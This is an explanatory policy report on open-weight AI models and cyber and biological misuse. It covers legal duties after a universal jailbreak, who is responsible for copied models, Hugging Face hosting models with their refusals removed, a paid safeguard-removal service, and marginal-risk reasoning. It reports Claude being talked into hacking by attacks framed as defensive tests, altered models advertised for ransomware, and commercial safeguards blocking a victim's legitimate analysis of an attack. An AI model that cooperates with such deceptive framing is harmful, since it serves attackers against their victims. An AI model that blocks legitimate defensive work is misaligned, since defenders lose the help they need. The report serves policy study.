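China's main rules on generative AI, the 2023 Interim Measures, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the problem by means such as retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. On paper, this duty to fix and report is broader than any in the EU or the US.

However, Graham Webster of Stanford notes that the rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse, according to The Next Web. A Chinese developer may therefore face more legal pressure over a jailbreak that produces banned political speech than over one that produces exploits. Separate rules from 2021 require makers of software and network equipment to report security flaws to the government within 48 hours, but it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as such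 a flaw.

The Interim Measures also don't cover someone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it in Germany. Z.ai has to control what its chatbot tells users in China, but these rules don't require it to make the published weights resist misuse abroad. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI, so the government seems unlikely to restrict open-weight releases for now.

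### One jailbreak in two models

Suppose two American companies each have more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 calculations. One sells access to a closed model, and the other has published its model's weights. Both models are available in California and the EU. On December 6, 2026, a researcher tells both companies about a universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, nobody has misused it.

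| Question | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Must the researcher report it? | No clear duty | No clear duty |
| Must the developer tell the EU or California? | Probably not, since nobody has been harmed | Same |
| Must it tell the federal government? | No, unless it has agreed to | Same |
| Must it act under EU law? | Yes, it must reduce the systemic risk, and it can update the service | Yes, but it is unclear what is enough for existing copies |
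| Must it act under California law? | Yes, if its own framework requires it | Same |
| Must other hosts add a fix? | They usually depend on the developer's update | No clear duty |
| Must people running their own copies install a fix? | Does not arise | No clear duty |

California's requirement that companies follow their published frameworks could be quite effective. If either company has promised to fix universal jailbreaks within 30 days, the state can penalise it for breaking the promise. A company that promised only to "respond appropriately" would be much harder to penalise, which gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. Either company could also be making an illegal false statement about catastrophic risk if it continues to claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak.

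Suppose someone uses the jailbreak to make a weapon that kills 60 people. If a company learns that its model gave expert-level help, it must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days and a serious incident to the EU's AI Office. If the company has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, it must make the EU report within 10 days. If the attacker may strike again, the company must warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

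The closed model's developer could find the attacker's conversations in its logs. If the attacker used a self-hosted copy of the open-weight model, that model's developer might learn about its role only from a police investigation, or might never learn of it. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that cannot see how people use its model may never have anything to report.

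## Who is responsible for an open-weight model once it has been copied?

Everyone who handles a copy of an open-weight model is responsible for what they can still see and change. The developer is responsible for the decision to publish, because nobody can reverse it. After that, whoever hosts, alters, sells or runs a copy controls it and should take on most of the responsibility for it. This arrangement works well for companies but badly for anonymous individuals.

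### From the developer to the user

Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions. It finds GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, rents servers from a cloud company to run it, and connects it to customers' accounts. Five parties now influence what the model does.

| Party | What it knows | What it can still change | What others can fairly ask of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, but not who runs copies | Its own service and future versions | Test the model with refusals removed, publish its weaknesses and warn hosts about new ones |
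| Hosting platform | The uploader's account, the model's description and the number of downloads | What stays on its site and who may download it | Enforce its own rules and respond to reports |
| Cloud provider | Who pays for the servers, and the requests too if it runs the model itself | Customers' accounts, and filters on any model it runs | Filter the models it runs and investigate credible reports of attacks |
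| Business | What the product is for, who uses it and what it can access | Instructions, filters, permissions and the choice of model | Test the finished product and fix its faults |
| End user | Their own purpose | How they use the product, or everything if they host the model themselves | Obey the law |

A cloud provider's duties depend on what it sells. If it runs GLM-5.3 itself and charges for each answer, it can filter and log every request, as the model's developer, Z.ai, can on its own service. If it only rents out chips, it can't see what customers are doing without inspecting their private data, which a customer such as a bank wouldn't accept. It can still close an account after a victim traces an attack to its servers.

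The bank should be mostly responsible for what its assistant tells customers, because only the bank can test the model with its own instructions, data and permissions. But it needs accurate information to do that. If a developer publishes coding scores and leaves out the safeguard results, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, it shares the blame when a customer's product fails in a way those results would have predicted.

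*When guardrails go wrong*, an essay on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, places more of the responsibility on users. It compares a language model to a hammer, which helps or harms mainly according to how someone uses it. This is reasonable for an identifiable, regulated user such as a bank, but much less convincing for an anonymous person with a downloaded copy, whom nobody can hold responsible in practice. Unlike a hammer, a capable model can also give a criminal new skills.

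### Altered copies on Hugging Face

Someone other than the developer or the user may remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for others. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated this kind of modification (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). MIT researcher Stephen Casper gave a count of about 7,000 in a talk the previous November (Casper, 2025, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). The two counts may have used different search terms, so they don't show that the number is falling.

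They are also a poor measure of danger. An old, small model without refusals is almost useless to a criminal, and one altered model can appear several times in different compressed versions. Altered copies of the most capable recent models matter far more. Stokel-Walker found versions of GLM-5.3 and a recent DeepSeek model that their uploaders advertised for cyberattacks. One version's creators said it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what a victim types) in tests. Uploaders have reason to exaggerate to attract downloads, but Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed make the claim believable.

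Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether a model without refusals breaks that rule, because its maker may not have designed it for a particular purpose. In early October, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had labelled for offensive cyber use. The same uploader kept another altered GLM-5.3 on the site with a more neutral description. Users must accept conditions to download it, and the uploader says it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

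If the decision depended on the description, the rule is very easy to get around. It would be better to judge the altered model by what it can do. Hugging Face could start with the small number of uploads based on models already known to write working exploits, and leave the thousands of others alone. For the most capable ones, it could require downloaders to prove who they are, which would still give security researchers access.

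After a security firm found fake accounts posing as well-known businesses and a fake 23andMe model that hid password-stealing code, Hugging Face added a scanner that checks uploads for malicious code and shows users the results before they download a file, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository*. The scanner won't find models without refusals, because they contain no malicious code, but many uploaders label these models themselves.

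A determined group can still remove the refusals on its own or get a copy elsewhere. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but told Stokel-Walker that criminals doing the work themselves is different from a popular site distributing the result to everyone. According to Anthropic's figures, doing that work on GLM-5.3 takes a few thousand dollars and some expertise. Taking copies down restores some of that barrier, mainly for people without much skill.

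### Safeguard removal as a business

A start-up sells access to altered models, including a version of GLM-5.3, from $20 a month. It launched in September 2026, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026). Its customers don't need their own hardware or any knowledge of how to change a model.

Mills says that independent testing showed the service stripping safeguards from major models in under ten minutes, but the test described in the article took place in May, four months before the service launched. In it, the Financial Times and the safety group Alice used similar tools on Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. The article also says the start-up's own models have produced password-stealing code and instructions for growing dangerous pathogens, but it doesn't name the tester. The service's existence is better established than the danger of its answers.

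A paid service is in one way easier to control than a free download. The company runs the models itself, so it has customers' payment details and can see their requests. Unlike Z.ai, it can't claim not to know what people do with the model. It also offers business customers audit logs and custom rules for blocking or escalating answers. The company therefore has nearly all the control that Anthropic has over Claude, and it would be fair to expect it to use that control against customers who ask for help with weapons or attacks.

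Some customers will have good reasons to pay. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to find flaws by attacking their systems, need a model that doesn't refuse. The maker of one tool for removing refusals says most demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). The maker offers no figures, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect them, since the tool runs on users' own machines.

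### Documented misuse

The public record contains more serious cyberattacks with closed models than with open-weight ones. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two cases reported by Anthropic. In August 2025, the company reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November, it reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had directed Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few, after getting it to cooperate by presenting the attacks as defensive security tests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) notes another case, made public in September 2026, in which someone used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

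For open-weight models, the clearest evidence of harm concerns synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper says offenders prefer these models because they run offline on their own devices, where few people have a chance to intervene. In cybersecurity, there is more evidence of interest than of damage. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, Jason Baker, a security consultant at GuidePoint Security, saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Baker also said that much of the AI-written malware in circulation wasn't very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

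By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*

Lambert has a point, because a model that made hacking dramatically easier should eventually cause a visible rise in attacks, even if investigators couldn't identify the model. But a month is a short time, and misuse of a self-hosted model is unusually hard to detect. Anthropic found the attacks carried out through its service because it could read the conversations, but the victim of an attack that used a self-hosted model sees only the break-in.

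This difference could badly distort the public record of misuse. Suppose criminals misuse a closed model and an open-weight model 100 times each. If the closed model's developer detects half of the cases on its service, and investigators trace 2% of the remaining cases, the public will learn of about 50 cases involving the closed model and two involving the open one. These percentages are invented, but we can't tell from a count of published cases which kind of model criminals misuse more.

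### What the developer can still do

An open-weight developer has several useful options after it learns of a problem, though few of them affect copies that people have already downloaded.

| Action | Whom it protects | Effect on old copies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a warning | Owners who read it and add protections | None by itself |
| Release a safer version | New users, and owners who switch | None unless the owner replaces the copy |
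| Notify hosts | The public, from people who rely on those hosts | Hosts can update, filter or remove their copies, but private ones stay the same |
| Update its own service | The public, from people who misuse that service | None |
| Enforce its licence | The public, from companies that break the terms | It may stop a known company, but not an anonymous user |
| Hold back the next release | Everyone, unless a rival publishes something similar | None, but old copies become less useful as defenders fix flaws |

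Licences give developers less control over how their models are used than they seem to. Z.ai released a model with 320 billion weights under an MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice, so the developer has no terms to enforce against misuse. The full GLM-5.3 has a stricter licence that includes a security review, but the review applies only to very large companies, not to a start-up selling altered copies.

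A stricter licence could ban the sale of versions without safeguards. The developer could then sue an identifiable company that sold one and ask Hugging Face to remove copies that break the terms, but the developer would not know whom to sue over a copy on a criminal's own server.

Holding back the next model is the developer's strongest remaining option. If a developer learns that people are using its current model for attacks, it can't undo that release, but it can avoid giving them a better model. Z.ai doesn't seem inclined to hold back. According to Axios, its founder, Tang Jie, said around the time of GLM-5.2's release that the company would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026.

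### The arguments for and against open release

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", The Next Web reports. This position is narrower than opposing open weights in general, since most models can't do anything very dangerous. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face stresses how much open models help defenders.

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, carrying out tens of thousands of automated actions, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Boudier (2026) writes in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that the services' safeguards blocked the analysis because it involved sending them large amounts of real attack material. The company then used a model it could run itself. Boudier, who works at Hugging Face, advises other security teams to set one up before they need it.

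This is the best example for Delangue's side, because a wide safety margin stopped a victim from understanding an attack while it mattered. It shows that defenders need a model that will help them in an emergency, but it doesn't quite show that everyone else needs the same model. A closed developer could have approved Hugging Face in advance, as Anthropic did for the organisations that use Mythos 5, although approval takes time and a small company may never get it. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models.

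The companies debating open models have a financial interest in the outcome, so none of them is a neutral judge, though their arguments still deserve an answer on their merits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and has announced that it is buying Hugging Face. Anthropic sells access to a closed model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with advanced cyber skills three days after GLM-5.3's launch, and OpenAI also competes with Z.ai.

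Some arguments for openness have nothing to do with cybersecurity. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest is that openness prevents a great concentration of power and treats the technology as a public good. Filters and vetted access can't address this concern, because they leave a few companies deciding who may use the best models and for what. The UK AI Security Institute recognizes both the benefits of open weights for privacy, stability and research and the developer's permanent loss of control.

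Other critics think restrictions won't work. A column in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems. Governments should do that whether or not open weights are restricted. But even a temporary restriction can be worth having, for example if it keeps a model from most criminals for six months and defenders fix their systems in that time.

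Even people close to the technique for removing refusals disagree about it. Andrew Arditi, whose research made it possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like users to be able to customise a model without removing nearly all of its limits, according to 何. Catherine Flick, a professor who works on technology ethics, thinks the benefits of altered models don't justify the risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise with several levels of openness, in which a developer releases a model more openly only after showing that it is safe to do so. That is a sensible way to make release decisions, but it doesn't address what should happen after someone removes the refusals from a model that was judged safe.

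### The marginal-risk test

Much of the disagreement turns on what a release adds to the tools that attackers already have. This is the marginal-risk test:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

People often apply the test by asking how far open models are behind closed ones. AISI's July 2026 estimate for cyber ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four- and five-month figures come from 70 short tasks. On a simulated company network, where a full attack took 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers that comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3 using a combined index of cyber tests from the research group Epoch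 AI.

GLM-5.2 could add significant risk even though Claude Opus 4.6 could already do the same things four months earlier, because attackers can use an open-weight model more freely. Anyone who used Opus 4.6 for crime risked a refusal, a ban and a record of every request. Saxe argues that the important change is private use, because criminals could run teams of hacking agents through a whole break-in without a provider watching.

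How much that adds depends on the attacker. A well-funded group can buy stolen or resold accounts on closed services, and the hackers in Anthropic's espionage case got Claude to do a lot of work before the company stopped them. For attackers like these, GLM-5.2 was probably a convenience. A less skilled criminal whom commercial services keep refusing or banning gains much more.

Price also affects marginal risk. In AISI's tests, a long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, so the extra runs might not help with the hardest steps, but they would let a criminal attack many more easy targets.

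The best way to judge how much a new model helps most attackers is to compare it with the strongest open-weight model already available. By that standard, GLM-5.3 added a lot, because it was much better at writing exploits than Kimi K3, whose developer had announced an open release for the end of July.

The gap between open and closed models is more useful as a forecast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI's estimated gap of four to seven months would have open models catching up between August and November. AISI warned in July that the estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match those advances. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, within that range, and the model did about as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests.

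Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, found that Kimi performed about as well on new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June only to approved organisations. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed one attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. That is far too few attempts to rank them. Kimi refused no requests, and each success cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. Neither model completed the hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models had.

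Kimi K3.1 Pro also allows a rough estimate of what Z.ai could have achieved by keeping GLM-5.3 private. AISI calls Kimi the first open-weight model at its level, so it is probably at least as capable as GLM-5.3. If Moonshot would have published it anyway, holding back GLM-5.3 would have delayed attackers by two or three months. That is much less than permanently denying them the ability, but it isn't trivial, since trusted defenders with Mythos Preview had already used a head start of a few months to find thousands of flaws.

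The same reasoning can produce a bad result when several developers follow it. Suppose an ability causes $20 million of extra damage for each month that criminals have it, and four companies are ready to publish models that provide it. If one company holds back, the other three publish anyway, so each can correctly say that its own release adds almost nothing. But if all four waited six months, they would prevent $120 million of damage. An agreement among developers, or a rule that applies to all of them, could bring about that delay, though it would have to include companies in both China and the United States.

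The test should also measure benefits by what a release adds to what defenders already have. A company with access to Mythos 5 gains little from a weaker open model, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software and can't get approved access may gain a lot. Closed developers can therefore lower the marginal benefit of a dangerous open release by giving more defenders access to their own models.
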